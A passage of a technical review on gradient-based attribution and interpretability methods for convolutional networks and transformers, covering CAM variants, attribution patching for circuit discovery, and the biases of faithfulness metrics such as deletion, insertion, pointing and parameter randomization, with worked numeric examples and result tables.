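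Qiu and colleagues' FG-CAM uses the network's weights to add detail. It computes Grad-CAM's products of weight and activation at the last layer but keeps the channels separate. It then uses a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation to distribute each product among the activations in the previous layer that contributed to it, and repeats this until it reaches the desired resolution. Finally, it adds up the channels.

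For example, suppose a deep cell has an importance of 6 and receives three activations: 2 with a weight of 1, 1 with a weight of 4, and 3 with a weight of −2. The positive products are 2 and 4, so the first activation gets 2 and the second gets 4. The third gets nothing because the rule ignores negative weights.

This is better than copying edges, because a strong edge gets no credit if the deep feature doesn't use it. However, the rule for dividing up a cell's importance is the same for every class, so the class score determines only how important each deep feature is. The rest of the detail shows how the network built that feature.

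FG-CAM's results barely depended on the resolution. In the test that blurred half of the pixels, its average drop was 18.7%, 19.6% and 19.7% on the three grids, while Grad-CAM's rose from 44.5% to 83.8%. At the pixel level, FG-CAM's drop was 16.8%, compared with 25.5% for layer-wise relevance propagation. But the comparison leaves out Grad-CAM at its usual last layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid in this version of the network, so it doesn't show that FG-CAM's fine maps are more faithful than the coarse map people normally use. FG-CAM also starts from Grad-CAM's weights, so it can inherit their errors.

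Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, propose a simpler method, RefineCAM, which works with any CAM-style map. It computes the map at a shallow layer and at several deeper ones, enlarges them all to the size of the picture, multiplies them pixel by pixel and rescales the result. A pixel with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three maps gets a product of about 0.5, while a background edge with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 gets 0.05. Multiplication can therefore remove noise, but it can't restore a region that one of the maps missed.

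The source of RefineCAM's detail depends on the method it refines. With LayerCAM, the shallow map uses a separate gradient for each cell, so some of the detail reflects the class score. With Grad-CAM++, each shallow channel has a single weight for all its cells, and the detail mostly shows where edges lie within the region that the deeper maps highlight.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images using a composite score that has a maximum of 1 and is higher for maps that are compact as well as faithful. The table shows the shallow map's score before and after refinement.

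| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

RefineCAM usually helped the methods with one weight per channel, although it made Grad-CAM++ worse on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. LayerCAM, which already keeps gradients separate, gained little, and Guided Grad-CAM got worse on every network. As with FG-CAM, the starting point was a shallow map, so the gains don't show that a refined map is better than an ordinary last-layer map.

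Some of the gain may also come from compactness alone. Domeniconi and colleagues compared multiplying the maps with taking their geometric mean. For LayerCAM, multiplication scored 0.74 and the geometric mean scored 0.70. Both methods rank the pixels in the same order, because the geometric mean is a root of the product. Multiplication only makes the weaker pixels darker relative to the brightest ones.

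## How are gradients pooled in transformers?

A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, which are patches of a picture or pieces of a text. Each token is a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called its hidden dimensions. In an attention layer, each token takes in information from other tokens in proportions called attention weights. The layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes every token separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

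The same choices apply as in convolutional networks, with tokens in place of cells and hidden dimensions in place of channels. A method can average a hidden dimension's gradients over all tokens, as Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients over all cells, or keep a separate gradient for every token, as HiResCAM does for every cell. Methods that explain attention weights also have to pool over heads.

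### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

A typical vision transformer splits an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token. It often adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. To apply Grad-CAM, one records the tokens at some layer, sets the class token aside and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. Each hidden dimension then forms a feature map, and the rest of the method is unchanged.

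However, the recipe fails at the last layer if the classifier reads only the class token:

y = w · h_class + b

Here h_class is the class token's vector after the last layer. Changing a patch token at this point has no effect on y, so all 196 patch tokens have zero gradient, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both produce a blank map. The blank map is correct, because the patch information that affects y is already in the class token. The same happens in a language model, which predicts the next word from the last token's vector.

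One therefore has to explain an earlier layer, such as the input to the last attention layer. Suppose that this layer has one head, that its attention weights are fixed and that everything after it is linear. If the class token gives patch token i an attention weight of a_i, the patches contribute

Σ_i a_i · (u · h_i)

to the score, where h_i is the token's vector and u is a vector that combines the weights of the later steps. The gradient at token i is a_i·u, so it differs between tokens only because the attention weights differ. Averaging the gradients over tokens removes exactly this difference.

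For example, if u·h_i is 4 for each of two patch tokens and their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, HiResCAM gives 3.6 and 0.4, which are the tokens' true contributions. The mean attention weight is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives 2 for both. In a real transformer, changing a token also changes the attention weights, so HiResCAM is no longer exact. Grad-CAM still doesn't account for how much attention each patch received.

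Averaging the gradients does no harm in networks such as the Swin Transformer, which average their final tokens before classifying. All the tokens then have the same gradient, as in a CAM network.

A token's position is also a less reliable sign of which pixels influenced it than a cell's position in a convolutional feature map. In a standard vision transformer, every token can attend to every other from the first layer, so a token in a late layer may carry information from anywhere in the image.

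### Weighting attention by its gradient

Attention weights used alone as an explanation show only how much one token draws on another. The information drawn may be irrelevant to the class or count against it. Multiplying each weight by its gradient corrects for this. In the example above, the gradient of the score with respect to a_i is u·h_i, so the product is a_i·(u·h_i), the same contribution that HiResCAM computes.

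Chefer and colleagues' generic attention-model explainability (2021) is the best-known method of this type. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, describe it as a combination of attention and gradient maps. Li, Yin and Smith (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding*, use a similar formula for each layer:

S = mean over heads of ReLU( ∂y/∂P ⊙ P ) + I

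P is one head's table of attention weights, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each token it attends to. The identity matrix I represents what each token keeps of its own vector through the residual stream. Chefer and colleagues multiply such tables across layers to trace the output back to the input tokens.

The ReLU comes before the average over heads, which raises the same issue as in LayerCAM. Suppose two heads pass information from the same patch to the class token, and their products are 2 and −2. Clipping first and then averaging gives 1, while averaging first gives 0. The patch has no net effect on the score, so 0 is the better estimate of its contribution, although a reader can tell from the 1 that the network used the patch.

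Li and colleagues developed their method for cross-attention, in which one sequence draws on another. They applied it to TULIP, a transformer that predicts whether an immune cell's receptor will bind to a peptide (a short protein fragment). One step in the method takes each token's highest value across all receiving tokens, so a token can score highly even if only one of them uses it.

They used 274 molecular structures to test whether high scores identified the parts of the molecules that lie close together. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.549 for each of the two receptor chains and 0.602 for the peptide. These figures were higher than for all the other methods, including Grad-CAM, but they are still low. The other methods used only the self-attention layers because they don't support cross-attention. A faithful explanation would also do badly on this test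 if TULIP relied on something other than physical contact.

### One score for each word

Attribution methods for text usually give each token a single score, computed from its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the network's input. Gradient times input gives one product per dimension of the embedding. To get a single score, one can either sum the signed products, which gives the dot product of gradient and embedding, or take their norm.

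Here are three words from a film review, with two hidden dimensions each. The score is for "positive review".

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | Products | Dot product | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | [1, 2] | [2, 1] | 2, 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| dull | [1, −2] | [1, 2] | 1, −4 | −3 | 4.1 |
| the | [3, 1] | [1, −3] | 3, −3 | 0 | 4.2 |

If the score is linear in the embeddings, zeroing the embedding of "superb" lowers the score by 4, zeroing that of "dull" raises it by 3, and zeroing that of "the" changes nothing. The dot product gives the correct contribution for all three words. The norm ranks "the" highest and can't show that "dull" lowers the score.

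The norm also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. If we rotate the axes of the hidden dimensions and adjust the weights to match, the network computes exactly the same outputs. In the table, the gradient and embedding of "the" are at right angles, so their dot product is 0 however the axes are rotated. But if one axis pointed along the embedding, both products would be zero, and the norm would fall from 4.2 to 0.

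The norm does have the advantage that a high value indicates when a small error in the gradient could greatly change a dot product near zero. This can happen because such a dot product may be the sum of large products that almost cancel.

The choice of baseline is a problem for both numbers. An all-zero embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the effect of setting an embedding to zero is hard to interpret. It often makes more sense to ask what would happen if a different word were there.

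### Attribution patching

One can answer this question for any component of a network, such as an attention head, with activation patching. One runs the model on an original prompt and on an alternative prompt, then runs it on the original again using the component's activation from the alternative. The component's effect is the change in output between the two runs on the original prompt.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which should continue with "Jessica". In the alternative prompt, Ashley gives the drink to Michael. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is a standard test case.

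Every replacement takes a separate forward pass. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed for language models in 2022, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the original and alternative prompts, and m is the output measure, such as the difference between the logits of two names. The gradient comes from the original prompt. If a′ is zero, the result is minus the dot product of the gradient and the activation. Attribution patching is therefore gradient times input, but with activations from the alternative prompt as a more realistic baseline than zero.

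Summing over the hidden dimensions with signs kept is correct here, because activation patching replaces the whole vector at once. Summing over positions is more questionable. The same head operates at every token, and many methods give it a single score for the whole prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, sums the scores over all positions.

Suppose the effect of a head is +2 at one token and −2 at another. The signed average is 0, which makes the head look irrelevant, whereas the average of the absolute values is 2. Zero is the correct net effect of replacing the head's output at both tokens if the effects add up, but it would cause someone looking for the parts of the model that take part in the task to miss this head.

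Researchers often apply attribution patching to the connections between components, called edges, to find a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform a task by itself. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task once with signed sums over positions and once with absolute values, to measure how much cancellation matters. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that signs cancelled 7–13% of the total absolute score across positions in five models, a modest loss that can still change which edges rank highest.

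Summing absolute values creates a different problem. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of 20 positions totals 20 and outranks an edge with an effect of 10 at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues compared absolute sums with the maximum over positions, 17.5% of the entries in the top 1% differed, compared with 3.6% for the control.

One solution is to keep a separate score for each position. In a test with GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the answer must be a later year, circuits that could include an edge at some positions and not at others were about as faithful as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude more edges.

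When prompts differ in length, position 5 may hold the subject of one prompt and the verb of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore group tokens into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. Their method sums signed scores within each span and averages them over the prompts, so opposite effects can still cancel out.

Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimated effect for each pair of prompts before averaging over the pairs. This gives a high score to a component that helps on half the pairs and hurts equally on the other half, although its average effect is zero. They accept such false positives because they check the highest-ranked components by actual patching, but would never check one that was wrongly ranked low.

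### Flat regions and competing paths

Kramár and colleagues identify two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturation in the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores differ by 10. The token with the higher score gets a weight of 0.99995. The softmax is nearly flat there, so the gradient is only 0.000045. If the alternative prompt reverses the difference to −10, the weight falls to almost zero, but the gradient-based estimate is a fall of only 0.0009.

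Their correction recomputes the softmax with the replaced values and multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two forward passes. With the correction, attribution patching missed far fewer important components in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters.

The other reason is that effects along different paths through the network can cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, the estimated total effect is 0.1, so a 10% error on one path becomes a 90% error in the total.

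GradDrop, their remedy, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the example model has 12 layers. Blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 10 gives 0.1. The total is 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. The close match is partly luck, but the component no longer disappears from the ranking.

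GradDrop is most useful for a single pair of prompts. This kind of cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many pairs already makes a component less likely to go unnoticed. For many pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its method, relevance patching, treats some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input z by a factor that depends on z. Relevance patching holds this factor fixed, so the backward pass uses GELU(z)/z instead of the derivative. Relevance patching also fixes the scaling factor in each normalisation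 layer.

They compared both methods with actual activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table shows each method's correlation with the measured effects for four of the eight models, with attribution patching first.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 |
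| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 |

Attribution patching was better in only one of the 24 comparisons, the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. Both methods sum over the hidden dimensions and keep the signs, so the high correlations show that signed sums can predict real effects well when the backward pass is reliable. A norm is never negative, so it could not do this for components with negative effects.

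The evidence comes from one task and three sentence templates, and relevance patching was least accurate on the largest model, Qwen2 7B. Correlation also doesn't measure overall scale, so a method that estimated every effect at twice its true size would still score 1.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also modifies backpropagation, computing the softmax gradients at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly, so saturated heads get larger gradients.

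### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = a′ − a and H for the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation, the estimate becomes

effect ≈ δ · ∂m/∂a + ½ · δ · Hδ

For example, if m = a² and the activation falls from 1 to 0, the gradient predicts a change of −2. The second term adds 1, which gives the correct change of −1. If the replacement is zero, this is the same second-order correction as in Cai's method for convolutional networks. The correction is more useful in language models because most of them have smooth activation functions, while the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere.

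A high ratio of the correction to the original estimate also indicates that the estimate is unreliable, as in the example, where the ratio is 1/2. Zhang and Wang propose computing this ratio for every component and correcting only those where it is high.

They found that most of the error comes from the network's response after the replaced component, not from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.04). Corrections based on the activation function alone produced errors of more than 750%. These results don't discredit the softmax correction by Kramár and colleagues, which recomputes the softmax exactly instead of estimating its curvature.

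For large replacements, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one. Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. In their hardest test on smaller models, this version was more accurate than integrated gradients and used less than a third of the computation.

### Averaging between two prompts

Integrated gradients would normally need a separate path for every component. A variant called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) moves the input embeddings from the alternative prompt to the original in m steps and averages each component's gradient over those steps. This takes less computation because all components share the same m forward and backward passes. With a single step, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out, the method uses the gradient at the alternative prompt, so its result still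 differs from that of ordinary attribution patching.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested how well circuits found by each method reproduced the full model's behaviour. On a task about word categories, the EAP-IG circuit was fully faithful at 2,000 edges, while the one from plain attribution patching was only half as faithful. On subject–verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

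On the word-category task, EAP-IG beat activation patching, the method it is meant to approximate. This is possible because activation patching measures the effect of replacing one edge at a time, while a circuit test replaces all the edges outside the circuit together. A method can therefore estimate the effects of single edges less accurately and still choose a better set of edges.

A more elaborate path doesn't necessarily help. EAP-GP changes the path to avoid saturated regions, but it did much worse than EAP-IG on IOI in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). The area under the faithfulness curve was −0.97 for EAP-GP and 0.87 for EAP-IG on a standard model, and −0.70 and 0.60, respectively, on one trained to resist adversarial inputs. EAP-IG still did better with a different procedure for building circuits from the scores.

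### Attribution to learned features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a token's vector as a sum of a few learned features, each with its own direction, plus an error term. The attribution of a feature is the change in its activation times the dot product of its direction with the gradient. If one feature contributes 5 and another −5, they cancel in the score for the whole vector, but each feature still has its own score. Unlike individual hidden dimensions, the features often have a recognisable meaning.

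Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used such features to study how Pythia-70M matches verbs to their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas accounting for half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the computation. However, removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the features left out information that the model needed.

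Using *MIB*, a benchmark of four tasks and five models, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that learned features were no better than neurons at locating the variables a model uses in its computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* goes further and defends neurons as a basis for small circuits.

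## What do tests of faithfulness show?

When a single linear layer follows the explained layer, researchers can check a map against the terms that the network adds to get the score. Pixels and earlier layers usually have no such terms, so researchers need a substitute for the right answer. They remove parts of the picture and measure how the score changes, compare the map with the object's position, randomize the network's parameters, or build pictures and networks in which they know what matters. Every substitute has a bias, and several favour smooth maps like Grad-CAM's whether or not those maps are right.

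### Deletion and insertion

The insertion-minus-deletion score, which many papers call faithfulness, combines two tests. Deletion removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the map rates highest, and a low average probability for the class is better. Insertion adds pixels to a blank or blurred picture in the same order, and a high average probability is better.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels, and they can go wrong when neighbouring pixels carry the same information. Suppose a picture is a row of four pixels, each 1 if visible and 0 if removed, and the score is

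y = ½·max(x₁, x₂) + ½·max(x₃, x₄)

As in a max-pooling layer, one visible pixel from each pair is enough. All four pixels play the same role, so a fair map gives each of them 0.25. Now compare a smooth map of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 with a speckled one of 0.28, 0.24, 0.26, 0.22. The speckled map is much closer to the fair one, but it does worse at deletion:

| Pixels removed | Score, smooth map (order 1, 2, 3, 4) | Score, speckled map (order 1, 3, 2, 4) |
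|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The smooth map scores better because its order removes both members of the first pair before either member of the second. Similarly, removing pixels in the order given by an enlarged Grad-CAM map takes out connected patches, while the order given by a map of pixel gradients takes out scattered pixels whose neighbours can supply similar information.

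Insertion has the opposite bias in this example. It averages 0.75 for the smooth map and 0.875 for the speckled one, so the difference between insertion and deletion is 0.25 for both. But if a pair counted only when both of its pixels were visible, the smooth map would score better than the speckled one on insertion (0.5 to 0.375) and worse on deletion. Real networks are less symmetrical than this example, so the two biases need not cancel.

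Removing pixels also creates pictures unlike the ones the network learned from, so the probability may fall because the picture is strange rather than because evidence is missing. This can give a noisy map an undeserved advantage, because blacking out its scattered pixels covers the whole picture with speckle. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that a blanked patch can still influence the prediction through its shape and location. For example, blacking out exactly the pixels of a ball leaves a black disc, which the network could still use as evidence.

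ROAD ("remove and debias") reduces this problem by blending each removed pixel with its surroundings. It compares the class's probability after removing the least important pixels with the probability after removing the most important ones. The pictures look more natural, but blending may again give smooth maps an advantage, because it can restore a single missing pixel almost perfectly, but not a large hole.

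### Rankings that change with the network

Møller and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They turned pixels black for deletion and added them to a blurred picture for insertion. Their own method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
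|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

Grad-CAM++ was well ahead of integrated gradients on the two older convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and VGG-16), slightly behind on the newer ConvNeXt, and far behind on ViT, a vision transformer. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth, connected maps suit the older networks but not ConvNeXt and ViT, which cut the picture into patches. The table doesn't show whether pooling is responsible, because Grad-CAM++ also differs from integrated gradients in explaining a hidden layer rather than the pixels.

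The choice of filling also affects the result. In the main test by Møller and colleagues, which combines black with blur, integrated gradients beat RISE on ConvNeXt by 0.332 to 0.253. When they repeated the test on that network with one kind of filling at a time, RISE beat integrated gradients with noise (0.266 to 0.138), black (0.267 to 0.191) and blur (0.198 to 0.160). They conclude that the ranking appears stable, but the order of these two methods reversed between the main test and the repeats.

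*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) includes two maps made without using the network, one random and one that highlights the centre of the picture. On ResNet-50, the insertion scores were 0.352 for the random map, 0.467 for plain gradients, 0.577 for the centre map, 0.626 for SmoothGrad and 0.685 for Grad-CAM. The centre map had about two-thirds of Grad-CAM's advantage over the random map, and it scored well above plain gradients. Grad-CAM's remaining lead suggests that its map contains real information, but a map can get much of a high insertion score by being smooth and roughly centred.

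### Optimizing the test itself

Ra-NEM's second network receives the classifier's internal representations and learns to rank pixels so that the highest-ranked ones preserve the prediction. During training, the number of pixels to keep varies at random, so the training objective approximates the area under the insertion and deletion curves. Its good results show that this optimization succeeded, but they don't show that the curves measure the right thing. It also did worse than RISE and Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16. Møller and colleagues hypothesize that it doesn't always come first because it only predicts its maps, without optimizing them for the individual picture, and so can sometimes focus on the wrong areas.

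Search methods test candidate regions on the picture being explained. A greedy search over 64 regions tries each region alone and keeps the best, then tries adding each of the other 63 and again keeps the best. Continuing until all 64 are ranked takes 2,080 evaluations of the network. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that search methods score best on the insertion and deletion tests. It also points out that the best set of a given size need not consist of the regions a greedy search picks first.

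Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 when only the face is visible, 0.1 for either half of the body, 0.6 for the face and one half, and 0.9 for the two halves together. The best single region is the face, but the best pair is the two halves of the body, so no ranking can start with the face and also have the best pair in its first two places. Møller and colleagues prove that one ranking is best at every size if the best set of each size contains the best set of the next smaller size, but they concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many networks. A single heatmap therefore can't always give the best set at every size that an insertion curve tests, however the gradients were pooled.

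### Pointing at the object

The pointing game, which checks whether a map's brightest point falls on the object, doesn't require showing the network strange pictures, but it is valid only if the network relies on the object. It is also easy to get a fairly good score. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, the centre map scored 69.2%, compared with 80.6% for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 and 83.4% on VGG-16. The share of the map inside the object's box was 50.0% for the centre map, compared with 48.6% for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 and 52.6% on VGG-16.

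Coarse maps have an advantage because a large blob is likely to overlap a large object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of convolutional networks and vision transformers, makes this point about three transformers whose last layers have a 7 by 7 grid. Grad-CAM did well at the pointing game on these networks, but the brightest point of its map only had to land on a large object near the centre.

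The way the test handles ties can help coarse maps even more. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), KernelSHAP, which gives every pixel in a region the same value, had the best score on a ViT, 96.1%. All the pixels in its top region tie for brightest, and the test counted a hit if any of them lay on the object. When the test instead used one of the tied pixels, chosen at random, KernelSHAP no longer scored highest.

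A method can even score well while explaining very little. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports pointing scores on VGG-16 for existing methods at several layers. Guided backpropagation scored highest, with 88.7% at the fifth layer tested, compared with 85.5% for LayerCAM at the second. Yet at the pixel level, guided backpropagation barely depends on the class or on what the network has learned.

Improving a map's localization can make it less faithful by the removal tests. *Playing the Network Backward* proposes a version of layer-wise relevance propagation with adjustable settings. On the ViT, settings chosen for localization raised the share of the map on the object from 0.509 to 0.711, but worsened the score on pixel flipping, a kind of deletion test, from 6.97 to 7.48 (lower is better). The classifier and the basic method were the same in both cases, so neither explains why one measure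 improved while the other worsened.

### Randomizing the parameters

A randomization test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. One computes a map, replaces the trained parameters with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't explain what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed this test, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The result for gradient times input was less clear, because the method multiplies the gradients by the input picture and its pixel maps kept the picture's outlines.

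Binder, Weber and colleagues later raised two objections in a 2023 paper on the shortcomings of such tests. The first is that uninformative noise does very well. A map of fresh random numbers would pass perfectly because it has no correlation with the previous map. The second is that some similarity is legitimate when only the later layers are random, because the activations below them are unchanged and a cell with strong activations will probably still strongly affect the output. HiResCAM, for instance, gives zero to a cell with no active channels, whatever the head's weights are.

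The results of Møller and colleagues illustrate the first objection. They measured the rank correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks, counting a value near zero as a pass. Integrated gradients had correlations of 0.012 to 0.017 on all four networks, while Grad-CAM++ had 0.240 on ResNet-50, −0.002 on ConvNeXt and −0.485 on VGG-16. But integrated gradients was also far more sensitive to slight noise in the picture, scoring 1.360 on ResNet-50 compared with 0.284 for Grad-CAM++. A map that changes a lot when the picture barely changes will probably also change when the parameters do, so its low correlation is weak evidence of faithfulness.

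*Playing the Network Backward* reports conflicting results from two tests of ε-LRP on VGG-16, where the method is the same as gradient times input when ε is small. ε-LRP did best at pixel flipping, but after the network was completely randomized, the sizes of the values in its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals. The maps still looked alike even though the routes relevance took through the network had changed almost as much as they would between two random networks.

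A randomization test is therefore most useful for catching methods like guided backpropagation. Ranking the methods that pass by how little their maps resemble the originals after randomization would favour the noisiest methods.

### Pictures with a known answer

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the metrics on maps that were obviously useless. Average drop, for example, multiplies the picture by the map and measures how far the class's probability falls. A map of ones leaves the picture unchanged, so it gets a perfect score.

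A composite called ADCC was meant to prevent this. It is the harmonic mean of three numbers:

- one minus the average drop
- one minus the map's average value, which penalizes maps that highlight everything
- coherency, the correlation between the map and a second map computed after multiplying the picture by the first

Domeniconi and colleagues showed that a map without any information can get a respectable score on this measure. Their map is 0.5 everywhere except for two pixels, so it only dims the picture, which may hardly affect the prediction. If the drop is 0.1 and the two pixels stay where they are, the three numbers are 0.9, 0.5 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 0.73.

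Their alternative, ARCC, replaces average drop with the ROAD score. Removing the "most important" pixels of a nearly constant map has about the same effect as removing the "least important" ones, so its ROAD score is close to zero. Because ARCC is a harmonic mean, it then stays low even if the other parts are high. For instance, values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.25, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.63.

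Unlike ROAD, ARCC also depends on the size of the values. When Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of every value in a Grad-CAM++ map, their order stayed the same and most of the map became brighter. ROAD stayed at 0.71, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. The lower score is sensible if a map should be compact, but ARCC can also penalize a faithful map when the network uses most of the picture.

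To check the metrics, Domeniconi and colleagues made pictures of circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds had the same distribution for all six classes, so they couldn't help with classification, but the networks still reached about 99% accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues treated the shape's pixels as the correct answer and measured how well each metric agreed with the similarity between a map and those pixels. ARCC agreed best and average drop worst. On FunnyBirds, another artificial dataset, average drop was again worst, but ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

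These pictures are good evidence against average drop. They are weaker evidence for ARCC over ROAD, because many of the shapes are small, which gives an advantage to a metric that favours compact maps. The right answer is also only approximate, because a network might tell triangles from squares by their corners, and a faithful map would then leave out most of the shape.

Domeniconi and colleagues also used ARCC, a composite score, to test RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table compares the unrefined CAM-style maps, taken from the end of each network's first stage, with two methods that assign importance to the input pixels.

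| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Gradient times input beat both CAM-style methods on VGG-11 and lost to both on the other networks. As in Møller and colleagues' results, the ranking of the methods depends on the network, and the methods differ in both layer and pooling, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

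The last two rows are more useful for judging spatial averaging. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ explain the same layer and both discard negative gradients, but only Grad-CAM++ pools the remaining gradients over the grid. LayerCAM scored higher on all four networks, by 0.06 to 0.15. Comparing LayerCAM with Grad-CAM is less informative because they also treat negative gradients differently. However, the last two rows cover only a shallow layer, where a single weight per channel is known to work badly.

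The scores also varied widely between pictures, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4 for these two methods. The averages over 1,000 pictures are still precise enough for the differences to be meaningful, but for any single picture, the method with the lower average could easily have the better map.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) proposed removing the effect of depth by running every method at the same layers. The later paper by Rao and colleagues extends this to seven convolutional networks. To apply gradient times input to a hidden layer, they treat everything before that layer as preprocessing. At the final convolutional layer, gradient times input applied this way is the same as HiResCAM.

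They first used a grid version of the pointing game. Each test picture combines four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, and the network classifies each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. For the class of one photograph, the localization score is

L = positive attribution inside that photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

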